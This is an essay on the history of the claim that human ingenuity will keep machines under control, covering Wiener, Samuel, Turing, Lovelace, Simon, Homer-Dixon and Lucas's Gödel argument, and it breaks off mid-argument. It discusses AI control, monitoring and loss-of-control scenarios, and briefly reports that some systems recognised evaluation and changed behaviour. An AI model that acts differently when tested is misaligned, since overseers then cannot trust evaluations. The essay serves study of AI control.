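# The claim that human ingenuity will always keep pace with machines: its history, its predictions and its use as a case for AI control

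## What does the claim say, and what would test it?

The ingenuity claim is the view that human inventiveness will always be enough to keep people in control of machines, however capable the machines become. It is about as old as the electronic computer. Scientists argued over it in the 1950s and early 1960s, when programs began to learn from experience. Chess and Go players, and the programmers trying to beat them, argued over versions of it for the next half century. Versions also appear in the AI policy statements of autumn 2026.

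People who hold the view often hold it for quite different reasons. Four arguments lead to it, and because they all end in the same reassurance it is easy to run them together:

- Designer argument: nothing comes out of a machine that its makers did not put in, so it stays subject to them.
- Reserved-ability argument: some ability, such as intuition, insight or creativity, will always belong to people alone.
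- Pace argument: machines will improve, but people will improve their understanding and their safeguards at least as fast.
- Partnership argument: a person using a machine will always do better than the machine alone.

A single magazine feature supplies examples of the first three. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, written for the business magazine Fortune, relayed the opinions of Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM. Samuel insisted that a machine can do nothing until someone has shown it how to proceed. Man is the originator, in Burck's paraphrase, and so "will necessarily be on top". That is the designer argument. Samuel also thought that people would build better mechanical brains only as they came to understand thinking better, and that their ability to control such brains would grow along with the understanding, which is the pace argument. For the reserved-ability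 argument Burck could draw on the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who observed that human thought grows with the organism, depends on feeling and serves many motives at once. Neisser doubted that anybody would soon program all this into a computer. ("Soon" is weaker than "always", and people who repeat the argument tend to lose the difference.)

The partnership argument is easiest to picture in chess. A strong player uses an engine, meaning a program that plays a board game such as chess or Go, and can overrule it whenever its move looks wrong. If the player's judgement adds anything, the pair should beat the same engine playing alone.

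### From capability to control

The designer, reserved-ability and partnership arguments all start from what machines can do, or can do without help, but their conclusion is about control. Capability is how well a system performs a task, whoever directs it. Control is the power to notice what a machine is doing, understand it, and correct or stop it in time. These abilities can fail separately, so an operator lacks control if they see everything a system does but cannot tell what the actions are for, or if they understand the actions too late to intervene.

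Current technical usage is a little narrower. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, uses "control" to mean monitoring a finished system and intervening when necessary. A company can carry out this activity and still lack power over the system if its monitors miss something important.

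A machine can outperform people and still be under their control, as when a chess engine outplays every human being alive but its owner remains free to close the program. People can also lose control of a machine that isn't clever, simply because it is fast or, perhaps, because they habitually rely on it. Burck's article includes a worry raised by David Johnson, an academic, and Arthur Kobler, a psychologist, that military computers might react so fast that the people nominally making the judgements would have no time to make them. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define "passive loss of control" as a scenario in which people come to rely so heavily on AI for decisions and other important functions that human control weakens.

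So the three arguments need a further premise, and it helps to write it out:

1. Machines cannot do X (originate anything, create as people create, or do as well alone as with a human partner).
2. If machines cannot do X, people will stay in control of them.
3. Therefore, people will stay in control of machines.

Defenders of the ingenuity claim spend most of their effort on line 1. Line 2 is the control step, the inference from a limit on what machines can do to lasting human control over them. It may be sound for some values of X and unsound for others, but it is a separate premise and needs its own support. Neisser accepted a version of line 1 without drawing line 3. In Burck's account, he thought the computer's lack of emotion and its shallow motives were harmless in technical work, but extremely important and a reason to worry once people used it for social, military or moral decisions.

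The pace argument does not need the control step, because it is about understanding and safeguards from the start. It needs a comparison of how fast those improve and how fast machines improve. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) states that the capabilities an AI system would need to undermine human control depend on where people deploy it, what tools it has and what safeguards surround it, and that better safeguards raise the minimum capability needed. People can therefore keep raising that minimum by improving safeguards, but whether they raise it faster than machines improve is a separate question of fact.

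A learning machine is a program that changes its own behaviour from experience and so can learn to outplay its programmer, as Samuel's checkers program did. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools, with little direction. The difference from an engine matters for control, because an engine outputs a move on a board, while agents, as Casper and colleagues describe them, may create files, take actions on the web or delegate work to other agents. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. Most benchmarks measure capability, and they do so imperfectly. Casper and colleagues note consistent gaps between what benchmarks suggest agents can do and what agents do reliably in practice. They add that some recent systems have recognised when they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour. A high score is therefore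 decent evidence of a system's capability but poor evidence about whether people can control it.

### The argument from past success

A common argument that human understanding will keep up with machines is that it always has. The best-developed version of this argument comes from a dispute about natural resources that hardly involved computers.

Julian Simon, an American economist, argued in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981) that people do not run out of raw materials in any sense that matters to an economy, because they keep finding more or switching to something else. Simon, who did not think nature was limitlessly bountiful, based his case on present knowledge plus whatever further knowledge "the human imagination and human enterprise will develop in the future", in a passage from the book reproduced by MasterResource, a free-market energy blog. Much of his case therefore depends on knowledge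 that nobody can inspect yet.

Simon did give a mechanism for this confidence, however, in *Resources and Population*, which he wrote for physicists in 1996. He argued that when a larger and richer population wants more of some resource, the price rises, which makes it worthwhile to look for new supplies and substitutes. Most of the people who look will fail, but eventually some succeed, and he thought their discoveries leave everyone better off than if the shortage had never occurred. As evidence, he pointed to two centuries of falling real prices for food and raw materials, and to longer lives and better diets across the world.

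Simon also won a famous bet with the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected growing scarcity. In 1980 Ehrlich wagered that a set of metals would cost more in real terms ten years later. Chrome went from $3.90 a pound to $3.70 and tin from $8.72 to $3.88, according to the Independent Institute's *Apocalypse Not*, an admiring account of Simon's career. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

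Applied to machines, the reasoning would be that people have always met new problems with new ideas, and will meet the problems of AI in the same way. This conclusion is an induction from a good record, and it is bolder than Simon's own attitude would suggest. In a 1995 essay quoted by MasterResource, he denied preaching complacency and agreed with the pessimists that the world needs everyone's best efforts.

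The most direct reply came from Thomas Homer-Dixon, a political scientist then at the University of Toronto. In *The Ingenuity Gap*, an article that preceded a book of the same title, Homer-Dixon (1995) treated ingenuity as something a society needs in a certain amount and may not get. By ingenuity he meant ideas applied to practical problems, social as well as technical. A society's requirement for ingenuity when it faces a scarcity is the minimum that would keep people as satisfied as they were before. Its supply is what it actually delivers, which involves first thinking of a solution and then putting it into practice. A gap opens when the requirement grows faster than the supply.

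Homer-Dixon thought optimists assume that the supply of ideas will grow to meet any demand at almost no extra cost. Four things can prevent this. Markets may fail to put a price on the problem. Small, well-organised groups may block reforms that would hurt their interests. Money and trained people may be short. And science has its own limits, including the human mind's limited ability to grasp very complicated systems. Scarcity can also raise the need for ideas while reducing their supply. For example, a country with eroding farmland tends to pay for fertiliser before research on erosion-resistant crops, which leaves less money for the research.

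By the time of the book, Homer-Dixon was stressing the second stage. A Carnegie Endowment summary of a talk (2000) reported the view that human creativity is nearly infinite and that the shortfall arises in creating, implementing and delivering solutions. *Worrying Efficiently*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, similarly described the ingenuity that Homer-Dixon expected to run short as social (laws, institutions, agreements) rather than technical.

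Simon has much better data than Homer-Dixon. Anyone can look up the price of tin, but Homer-Dixon admitted that he had no precise measure of ingenuity. Nobody can therefore measure the gap he describes, which makes his theory hard to disprove. But tin prices are evidence about controlling machines only if that problem resembles resource scarcity, and there are at least three reasons to doubt that it does.

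Controlling machines differs from Simon's resource cases in three ways. First, his searchers succeed "eventually", which is good enough for metals because a copper shortage only makes copper expensive for a while, but keeping control by definition requires solutions to arrive in time. Homer-Dixon made a similar point about soils and forests, calling it a "huge gamble" to wait until scarcities are critical and trust that ideas will arrive, since some damage is irreversible. Second, scarcity raises a price that everybody can see and gives people a financial reason to respond, whereas no published price rises as people lose control of a machine. Third, human ingenuity produces the machines, as it did not produce the copper in the ground, so a more inventive society may face a harder control problem as well as having more ideas for solving it. In his own summary of the book, Homer-Dixon asks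 whether people can create ideas fast enough to solve the problems they have created.

Gerrie (2005), in *Are We Running Out of Ingenuity?*, argued that Homer-Dixon's book confused a lack of ingenuity with poor choices about the ingenuity people already have. The distinction matters for AI because Casper and colleagues judge that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and they call for stronger incentives for developers to adopt those methods. If they are right, people could have all the ingenuity the claim requires and still lose control because they failed to use it.

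### Tests, and the trouble with "always"

Simon was unusually willing to have his predictions tested. He had a standing offer to bet a week's or a month's pay that any trend in material human welfare would improve, and he let the other side choose the trend, the country and the year. A testable prediction about machines similarly needs a named task, a date, and a result that both sides agree beforehand will settle the question.

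Predictions from the early years of AI vary greatly in how testable they are, even when they come from one person. In 1957 Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer unrelated to the economist, forecast that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and that a computer would write music of aesthetic value. The chess forecast has a date, a task and an agreed way of telling whether it has come true, but the music forecast lacks the last of these. Marvin Minsky of MIT told Burck that a machine capable of reasonable conversation might arrive in ten years, or in five with hard work, or never if researchers loafed, a forecast that no outcome could have proved wrong.

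The claim that human ingenuity will always keep pace with machines can be refuted but never confirmed, because "always" sets no deadline. For example, a single machine that performs some task T would refute the statement that no machine will ever perform T, but a hundred years of failed machines would not confirm it, because the statement also covers every later year.

A good record is still some evidence, and Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose people have met *n* challenges from machines and kept control every time, that the challenges are all alike, and that, before seeing any of them, one regarded every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The rule then puts the chance of success in all of the next *m* challenges at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). After 20 successes, the chance of getting through the next one is 21/22, or about 95 per cent. The chance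 of getting through the next 20 is 21/41, or about 51 per cent. For the next thousand it is about 2 per cent, and it falls towards zero as *m* grows. The assumptions are crude, since later machines are not like earlier ones and people learn too, but the calculation shows how a record can make the next success very likely while giving almost no support to "always". Supporting "always" requires a reason why failure cannot happen, and the designer and reserved-ability arguments are attempts to supply one.

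The claim that people will keep control of AI is harder to test than a claim about any single task, because decisively refuting it would take a disaster. Bengio and colleagues define a loss of control scenario as one in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Usable evidence therefore has to come from smaller, recoverable failures and from experiments in which people try to supervise systems that outperform them.

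Another version of the claim shifts to a new skill once machines master the old one. People said chess required human insight until Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion in 1997, and many then said the same of Go until Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's strongest players in 2016. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell anticipated this shift. In a passage Burck quotes, they wrote that once a program's behaviour became rich enough to produce real surprise, people would have to call it creative "or we shall have to change our definition of creativity".

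Moving the claim can be an honest change to a statement with a different logical form, though it may look like cheating. "There is a task that no machine will ever do" is about one task at all times. "At every time there will be some task that no machine can yet do" lets the task change over time. This second statement can stay true for ever even if machines eventually do every particular task, so a machine's success at chess, or at any other single task, doesn't refute it. A test of the second statement would instead look at how long it takes before a machine can do each newly named task, and whether the tasks that remain have anything to do with noticing, understanding or stopping a machine.

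## Do machines only do what their makers put into them?

The designer argument is a century older than the electronic computer. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. Her remark was about originality, and other people later drew a conclusion from it about who would be in charge.

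Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, traces the revival of Lovelace's remark to Douglas Hartree, a British physicist and computer pioneer. In a letter to The Times in November 1946, Hartree objected to the phrase "electronic brain" because the machines "can only do precisely what they are instructed to do". In the summer of 1949 he cited Lovelace's words in support. That same summer, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued that no machine yet equalled a brain, and cited Descartes on the parrot, which repeats only what people have taught it.

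The opposite warning is nearly as old as Lovelace's notes. On 13 June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter called "Darwin Among the Machines", signed Cellarius. The writer was Samuel Butler, a young Englishman who, as Taylor and Dorin recount, had recently read *On the Origin of Species*. Butler was struck by how fast machinery was developing and expected it eventually to rule the people who built it. His prediction could come true even if Lovelace was right that machines originate nothing, because people could make all the improvements themselves while coming to depend on the results.

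### Turing, Shannon and Ashby

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer, replied to Lovelace and Hartree together in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950). "Lady Lovelace's objection" was the sixth of nine objections to machine intelligence that he discussed. He asked how anyone could be certain that their own original work was not just the growth of a seed planted by teaching. He also reported that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had not calculated carefully enough what they would do. He thought that people who deny machines can surprise anyone are assuming that as soon as a mind knows a fact, it also knows everything that follows from it.

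*Can I say, now machines can think?* (2023) replies that a human mistake is not evidence of creativity in a machine. That is a fair point about creativity, but who deserves the credit hardly matters in a dispute about control, because an operator who is surprised by a machine has failed to foresee what it would do.

Turing's other reply was that machines could learn. He proposed starting with a simple program, something like a child's mind, and educating it. He expected its teacher to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. Gonçalves points out that Turing also saw how a teacher could fake this, by arranging the machine's experiences so that it built itself into a form the teacher had intended all along. Turing considered this a gross form of cheating, almost as bad as hiding a man inside the machine. So learning is a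 counterexample to the designer argument only when the teacher does not already know how the lesson will turn out.

By about 1951 Turing had gone further. He began *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk to a discussion society in Manchester, with the commonplace that you cannot make a machine think for you. But once machines could think, he supposed, they would soon leave human powers behind. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. Intellectuals would have plenty to do in trying to keep up. At some stage, therefore, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Butler's later novel *Erewhon*. Turing inferred control directly from superior ability, without explaining how control would pass to machines. This inference is the control step in reverse and needs just as much support.

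The year before, *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (Shannon, 1950) had described a much less alarming case. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, observed that a chess program might well defeat its designer, but that the designer, if "sufficiently nettled", could then weaken its play by changing the program. In his example, the machine is better than its designer at chess but still under the designer's control. However, he had in mind a machine that does not learn from its mistakes, and he called this its chief weakness.

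W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and early cybernetician, asked whether a designer could give a machine better judgement about chess than the designer has, which is harder to explain than a machine that wins by calculating faster. In *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?* (1952), he argued that it was possible, using natural selection as his model. If the machine varies its way of playing at random and keeps the variations that win, the designer has to supply a source of variation and a rule for keeping winners, but doesn't have to know how to play chess well. Any skill the machine acquires beyond the designer's comes from the results of its games.

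Ashby's answer also complicates Shannon's reassurance. A designer who wrote the program's methods, as Shannon's did, knows which lines produce which play. Ashby's designer did not choose the methods that survived and may not know how to correct a particular fault without spoiling something else, although anybody can still make the program play worse or turn it off.

### Wiener's argument

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He attacked the designer argument in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, which *Science* published the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He described a popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it. He said people often took this to mean that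 a man-made machine must always remain subject to man, who could interfere with it or change its policy at any time. Wiener thought this whole attitude should be rejected.

His own case runs roughly as follows:

1. Learning machines can go beyond some of the limitations of their designers.
2. People may be able to understand anything such a machine does sooner or later, but perhaps not before the machine has finished doing it.
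3. Understanding that arrives after a disaster cannot prevent the disaster.
4. So, to ward off disasters, people's understanding of their machines must develop *pari passu* (in step) with the machines' performance.

Wiener based the opening premise on programs that play games. The simplest kind gives fixed numerical weights to such things as captured pieces and freedom of movement, and plays whichever move scores highest. A learning machine periodically examines past games to find weights that would have fitted the wins better than the losses, then plays on with those. According to Wiener, checkers programs of this kind became markedly better than their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. Their tactics could be quite unforeseen, and he thought that even the weights they arrived at showed originality.

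The second premise matters most. Wiener conceded that people may be unable, in principle, to build a machine whose behaviour they could never comprehend, but he argued that they may comprehend it too late. Let *h* be the time people need to notice what a machine is doing, work out what it means and act, and let *m* be the time before the consequences become irreversible. People have control only if *h* is smaller than *m*. The designer argument might show that *h* is finite, since people can presumably eventually find whatever they put into a machine, but a finite *h* can still exceed *m* by years.

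Wiener's illustration was a car that hits a wall before the driver has reacted. But people can also intervene too late when a machine is slow. Wiener also imagined a bottle factory programmed to maximise production, whose owner goes bankrupt after learning too late that it should have stopped six months earlier. The owner could follow the pace of bottle-making, but lacks the information that would show a reason to interfere.

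This is why Wiener did not think an off switch was enough. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has sound muscles but cannot stand up because he cannot sense the position of his body. Likewise, an operator may have full power to stop a machine but not know when to use it until it is too late. In the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, the boy might have drowned while looking up the spell to stop the broom.

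The factory also illustrates a separate danger, that people may give a machine the wrong purpose. Wiener expected militaries to use war games to train learning machines for nuclear war, since nobody could supply enough experience of actual nuclear war. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points even if the country did not survive. He concluded that when people cannot interfere efficiently with a machine once it has started, they had better be quite sure they have given it the purpose they really desire.

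Wiener also argued that slaveholders want their slaves to be intelligent, so as to be useful, and also subservient, but that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their duller Roman masters. This is the weakest part of the article, because a Greek philosopher in Rome had interests of his own before anyone enslaved him, and Wiener does not show that a machine must have any. The argument still supports a more modest point, that people who want an intelligent assistant to handle situations they have not thought about cannot have specified in advance exactly what it should do in them.

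Wiener conceded that most existing machines followed rigid policies and that engineers were only beginning to build machines whose policies improved with learning. The brain was still far better at the higher levels, where a system reorganises itself, and he expected that for a long time at least there would always be some level at which it was superior, "even though this level may shift upwards and upwards". Defenders of the ingenuity claim might have welcomed this concession, but Wiener worried about control anyway, because machines already performed some tasks too fast or too obscurely for people to follow, and a human advantage at other tasks does not help with those.

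Wiener's condition that understanding should advance at the same pace as performance is close to the pace argument. However, he stated it as a requirement rather than a prediction, and he gave reasons to doubt that people would meet it without effort.

### Samuel's refutation

Wiener's best evidence was Samuel's checkers program, and Samuel replied in Science on 16 September 1960. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, a newsletter article unsympathetic to Wiener, quotes that last sentence with the words "Wiener to the contrary", which *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* omits.

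Samuel's central claim was that any intentions a machine seems to have are either the programmer's, specified in advance, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from these by the programmer's rules. He held that a machine can do nothing uninstructed, a point he later repeated to Burck. He thought anyone who believes otherwise must either believe in magic or hold that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

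Some of his contemporaries accepted the last option. According to Burck, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon argued that a person is no more and no less determinate than a computer, because genes program a person at birth and the rest depends on what the person absorbs from life. Turing's question about the seed planted by teaching suggests a similar view. If everything a person does also comes from something put in earlier, then a machine could be original or dangerous even if everything it does comes from what its makers put into it.

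Samuel conceded more with the phrase "subsidiary intentions" than he seems to have noticed. Suppose a programmer instructs a machine to win at checkers, and the programmer's rules lead it to try to pen in the opponent's pieces. That aim is subsidiary in Samuel's sense because it follows from the programmer's goal and rules, but the programmer may never have thought of it. Samuel's account doesn't limit how many such aims a machine may derive or guarantee that the programmer would approve of them.

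By 1964, according to Burck, Samuel expected people to write programs that modify their own rules, modify the way they modify rules, and design a second, more powerful machine. But teaching a machine to be intelligent seemed to him to require a higher order of intelligence, "or at least of understanding", than the intelligence the machine would simulate.

He acknowledged an apparent exception. People might one day build a machine as complex as the brain, which would act independently of them. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, had already built the Perceptron, a device that learned to recognise letters by adjusting the connections between artificial nerve cells. Samuel guessed that the chance of constructing a reasonable copy of the brain was about the same as the chance of every American having a coronary on the same night. Burck estimated that a copy would cost more than $1 quintillion,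 at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection, but the article's own figures of 10 billion cells and up to 10,000 connections each give a total of about $1 trillion. The exception has turned out to matter more than the rule because, although nobody has copied a brain, networks of artificial nerve cells that adjust their own connections are now the standard way of building AI.

### How common was the argument?

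Samuel's view was close to the educated common sense of the time. He had earlier described the field as "neither a myth nor a threat to man" in *Artificial Intelligence* (Samuel, 1962). Burck stated the designer argument's premise in his own voice, as background. He wrote that a computer's conclusions are the logical consequences of its data and program, and that researchers cannot make it do anything original until they have painstakingly told it how to be original.

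A related idea was that computers, like other tools, are only as dangerous as their users. Robert Fano, who directed a large computing project at MIT, compared the computer to a knife in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a February 1964 feature in U.S. News & World Report that also included an interview with Wiener. A knife is harmless at dinner and a weapon in the wrong hands, and nobody would ban knives for that reason. The comparison covers misuse well enough, but a knife does nothing when nobody is holding it, so the comparison doesn't cover the factory that keeps making bottles.

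Burck reports that Neisser drew a warning from the premise that machines do only what their makers put into them. Neisser agreed that a computer could be relied on only in situations its programmer had anticipated. People expect a human decision maker to do the right thing in unexpected circumstances. If the premise is right, a machine will lack whatever its makers forgot to put in.

People still make this argument about machines much newer than the ones that prompted it. The American Scholar's *No Ghost in the Machine* defends a version under the heading of Lovelace's own phrase, and holds that the computer is valuable because it cannot think, which lets people do the thinking and store the results in a form that runs. According to *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025), researchers who doubt that AI can analyse interviews and similar material also rely on assumptions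 like Lovelace's. The article proposes, in Turing's spirit, to ask instead whether the systems produce new and useful insights. By that standard, there was already evidence against the designer argument in 1956, when Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw introduced the Logic Theory Program. In at least one case, Burck writes, the program found a shorter and more elegant proof than the one Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead had published in *Principia Mathematica*.

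### The checkers program as evidence

Wiener and Samuel were arguing about the same program. Samuel gave it a model of the board and had it look ahead through possible moves and replies, because an exhaustive search was impractical. He then added two ways of learning. The program stored past positions with their outcomes, and it improved how it evaluated positions, which is the adjustment of weights that Wiener described.

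A simplified example shows how such a program can depart from its author's expectations. Suppose it scores each move as

*score* = *a* × (pieces gained) + *b* × (change in freedom of movement),

and starts with *a* = 5 and *b* = 1. One available move wins a piece but costs three units of freedom, so it scores 5 − 3 = 2. Another wins nothing but gains one unit of freedom, so it scores 1. The program takes the piece. Now suppose that it loses many games from cramped positions and, as a result, raises *b* to 2. Taking the piece now scores 5 − 6 = −1, the quiet move scores 2, and the program turns down a free piece.

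The programmer wrote the formula and the rule for adjusting the weights, and in that sense put the move in. But the programmer did not choose the value 2, which came from the games, and will not know about it without looking. Looking is easy in a program with a short list of factors, but it becomes less informative as the list grows and each number means less by itself.

The accounts agree that the program came to beat Samuel. American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* says this happened quite early, though experienced players thought the program lacked any sustained strategy. In the U.S. News interview, Wiener gave the story an ending that flatters people, saying that the machine systematically defeated its inventor "until he learned a little more about checkers". According to Burck, by October of the same year the program was again, or still, consistently beating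 Samuel. In this one case, human learning perhaps kept pace with machine learning for a while, then stopped.

Samuel reconciled the program's win with his general view. He told Burck that it won through perfect memory, accuracy and speed, and used no information or technique that a person could not know. It did in seconds a detailed and unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. This may well be correct, but it is also the situation Wiener described, in which people could in principle understand the reasons for a machine's actions but would need far longer to do so than the machine takes to act.

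The program's most famous success was less impressive than its reputation. The editors of an early collection of AI papers had asked Samuel for an account of the program's best game, so in 1962 he matched it against Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut. IBM's newsletter called Nealey a former state champion and one of the nation's foremost players, but he did not win the state title until 1966. These details come from an account by Jonathan Schaeffer, whose program Chinook later played checkers at world-championship level. His account makes up most of the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*.

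Schaeffer used Chinook to reanalyse the game. It was heading for a draw until Nealey's sixteenth move, when he moved the last man guarding his back row and gave the program a king for nothing. The program then blundered too. Its twenty-fifth move, which Samuel praised as a masterstroke in his published notes, would have let Nealey draw, but Nealey missed the chance and lost. Nealey said afterwards that the machine had played the ending perfectly, but Schaeffer disagrees with nearly everything in Nealey's assessment.

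Nealey won the rematch the following year, with one win and five draws. The games were played by post over more than five months. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two contenders for the world championship, Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, and lost all eight.

By then, people were overestimating what checkers programs had achieved. The mathematician Richard Bellman wrote in 1965 that it seemed safe to expect a complete solution of checkers within ten years, and popular books and magazines of the late 1970s called checkers programs unbeatable, or virtually so. When Schaeffer asked a member of the Canadian research council in 1992 why it had turned down his request for money to work on checkers, the answer began, "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?"

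These corrections have little bearing on the designer argument. A machine would undermine that argument by exceeding its own maker in a skill the maker tried to give it. Samuel made the program, so it does not matter that Hellman could still beat it. The corrections do count against anyone who took the Nealey game as a sign that machines were about to overtake people generally.

The program also doesn't support one of Wiener's stronger statements, that learning machines "most definitely" escape from the completely effective control of the man who made them. Samuel could not foresee every move, so he lacked complete control if that includes foresight. But he could stop the program whenever he liked, inspect it, and change it before the next game. Its moves affected only a game of checkers. In the postal match it averaged about a minute per move, and its opponent averaged about three. In the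 notation used above, Samuel could make *m* as long as he liked. Wiener's evidence established that a machine can outplay its programmer, but his cases of lost control, the factory and the war machine, were still imaginary.

### What follows from having made the machine?

Samuel was right that the goals of his checkers program came from him. He chose winning as the criterion, and the learning routine adjusted the weights to meet it. The program itself had no desire to win. Wiener's talk of slaves dominating their masters suggests a machine with a will of its own, and Samuel's reply is a good answer to that suggestion.

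But most of Wiener's argument does not depend on machines having a will. The bottle factory bankrupts its owner because it pursues only the goal the owner gave it. Samuel treated malfunction as the one exception to the rule that only what goes in comes out, and nothing malfunctions in Wiener's examples. The two men therefore agreed that purposes come from people. Samuel found this reassuring, but Wiener thought people were bad at stating their purposes. In the 1964 interview, he said that the automaton may give you what you ask for "but it won't tell you what to ask for".

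The designer argument relies on an ambiguity in the words "put in". In one sense, makers put a result into a machine if it follows from the program and data they supplied. Samuel's slogan is then close to a truism, and it applies to disastrous results as much as to good ones. In a narrower sense, makers put in only the results they knew about and intended. They would have little to fear from a machine that could produce only those. But learning programs were built to produce other results too, and there would be little point in having one play thousands of games if its programmer already knew what it would find.

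In *God and Golem, Inc*, a short book on cybernetics and religion with a preface dated 1963, Wiener asks whether God can play a real game with one of his own creatures, as he seems to do with the Devil in the Book of Job. An omniscient being would find even chess and checkers trivial, because the rules already determine the best line of play. People knew the rules completely but had still not worked out that line. A creator who is not omniscient can therefore have a real contest with its creature, and may lose. The designer argument works only for programmers who can see at once everything that follows from what they have written, and no programmer can do that.

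Being able to foresee what a machine will do is also different from being able to correct it, and having made the machine guarantees neither. Samuel could not foresee all of his program's moves but could easily correct the program. The owner of an automatic factory might foresee that it will overproduce at some point but fail to notice when it does. Whether makers can correct a machine depends on the factors Wiener listed: how quickly it acts, what information reaches the operator, and whether anyone can reverse the effects.

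Samuel made a better argument to Burck. He said that control would grow with the understanding people need to build more capable machines. If so, people would meet Wiener's condition almost automatically. But people can understand how to build a machine that learns without understanding what it has learned. Samuel, for example, needed to know how a program could improve at checkers, but he did not need to know checkers well enough to beat the program.

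Samuel returned to the dispute in 1981, after Wiener's death in 1964. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) commented on a 1952 paper by Wiener that he considered much more level-headed than the later ones. Wiener saw no reason in 1952 why the age of machines should not be a great age of human prosperity and culture. He thought machines were far simpler in organisation than living things, and that their dangers lay in "our own stupidities and shortcomings", which they would embody, rather than in any independent will. This view was close to what Samuel told him in 1960.

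Samuel preferred the earlier Wiener, but thought Wiener's calm in 1952 rested partly on the mistaken belief that computers would always be severely limited compared with the brain. Wiener had taken some difficult tasks to be impossible. By 1981 computers were mainly used to store and process information, which Wiener had thought beyond them, and manufacturers were promising chips with a million elements on a square centimetre. According to Samuel, Wiener later developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and did not live to see that his fears were "largely unjustified".

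Wiener's tone varied, but he worried about badly chosen purposes throughout, so the story of a sensible man who became obsessed is too simple. Pessimists Archive describes an article that he drafted for The New York Times in 1949, three years before the paper Samuel admired. In the article, he already warned that machines will do what people ask and not what they ought to ask, and he ended by offering a choice between being humble and living well with machines, or being arrogant and dying.

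Samuel's verdict is a fair account of the years up to 1981. No machine had taken over, and computers had done a great deal of good. The verdict is weaker as a refutation, because Wiener's warning applied only to machines that learn, that act before people can follow them, and whose effects nobody can undo. Few machines in 1981 met that description, and Samuel remarked in the same comments that even the automatic factory Wiener had imagined was still not fully realised. Two decades without a disaster are weak evidence about a danger that had scarcely had a chance to arise. AI systems that learn most of their behaviour and act through other software are a much stronger test of Wiener's warning.

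## Does mathematics prove that a mind can always outdo a machine?

Most people who think that some ability will always belong to humans are generalising from what machines have failed to do so far. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas thought he could prove that minds will always have such an advantage. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, Lucas (1961) argued from Goedel's theorem that minds cannot be explained as machines, and reported that almost every mathematical logician he had asked confessed to similar thoughts. If the proof works, it justifies the word "always", which machines' past failures cannot.

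### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel published his first incompleteness theorem, which is about formal systems. A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference, written so precisely that a machine could check any proof in it line by line. It is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and that sentence's negation. Gödel proved that every consistent formal system strong enough for simple arithmetic has a true arithmetical sentence that the system cannot prove.

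Gödel gave each sentence and each proof a code number, which turns statements about proofs into statements about numbers. For any such system *F*, he could then construct a sentence *G* that is true exactly when *F* does not prove *G*. Suppose *F* did prove *G*. Checking that proof takes only arithmetic, which *F* can do, so *F* could also prove that *G* has a proof. That amounts to proving the negation of *G*, so *F* would be inconsistent. Therefore, if *F* is consistent, it does not prove *G*, which means *G* is true.

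A good deal depends on that "if". Let Con(*F*) be the arithmetical sentence that expresses *F*'s consistency. The reasoning establishes

Con(*F*) → *G*,

and *F* is itself strong enough to prove this conditional. What a consistent *F* cannot prove is Con(*F*), since it could then put the two together and obtain *G*. (This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.) Adding *G* as a new axiom only produces a larger system, with a new unprovable sentence of its own.

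### Lucas's argument

Lucas's reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Any machine that produces mathematical truths corresponds to a formal system, with its initial setup as the axioms and its operations as the rules.
2. If that system is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, it has a true sentence *G* that the machine cannot prove.
3. A human mind, by following Gödel's reasoning, can see that *G* is true.
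4. So the mind can do something that this machine cannot.
5. The same goes for every other machine, so the mind is not a machine.

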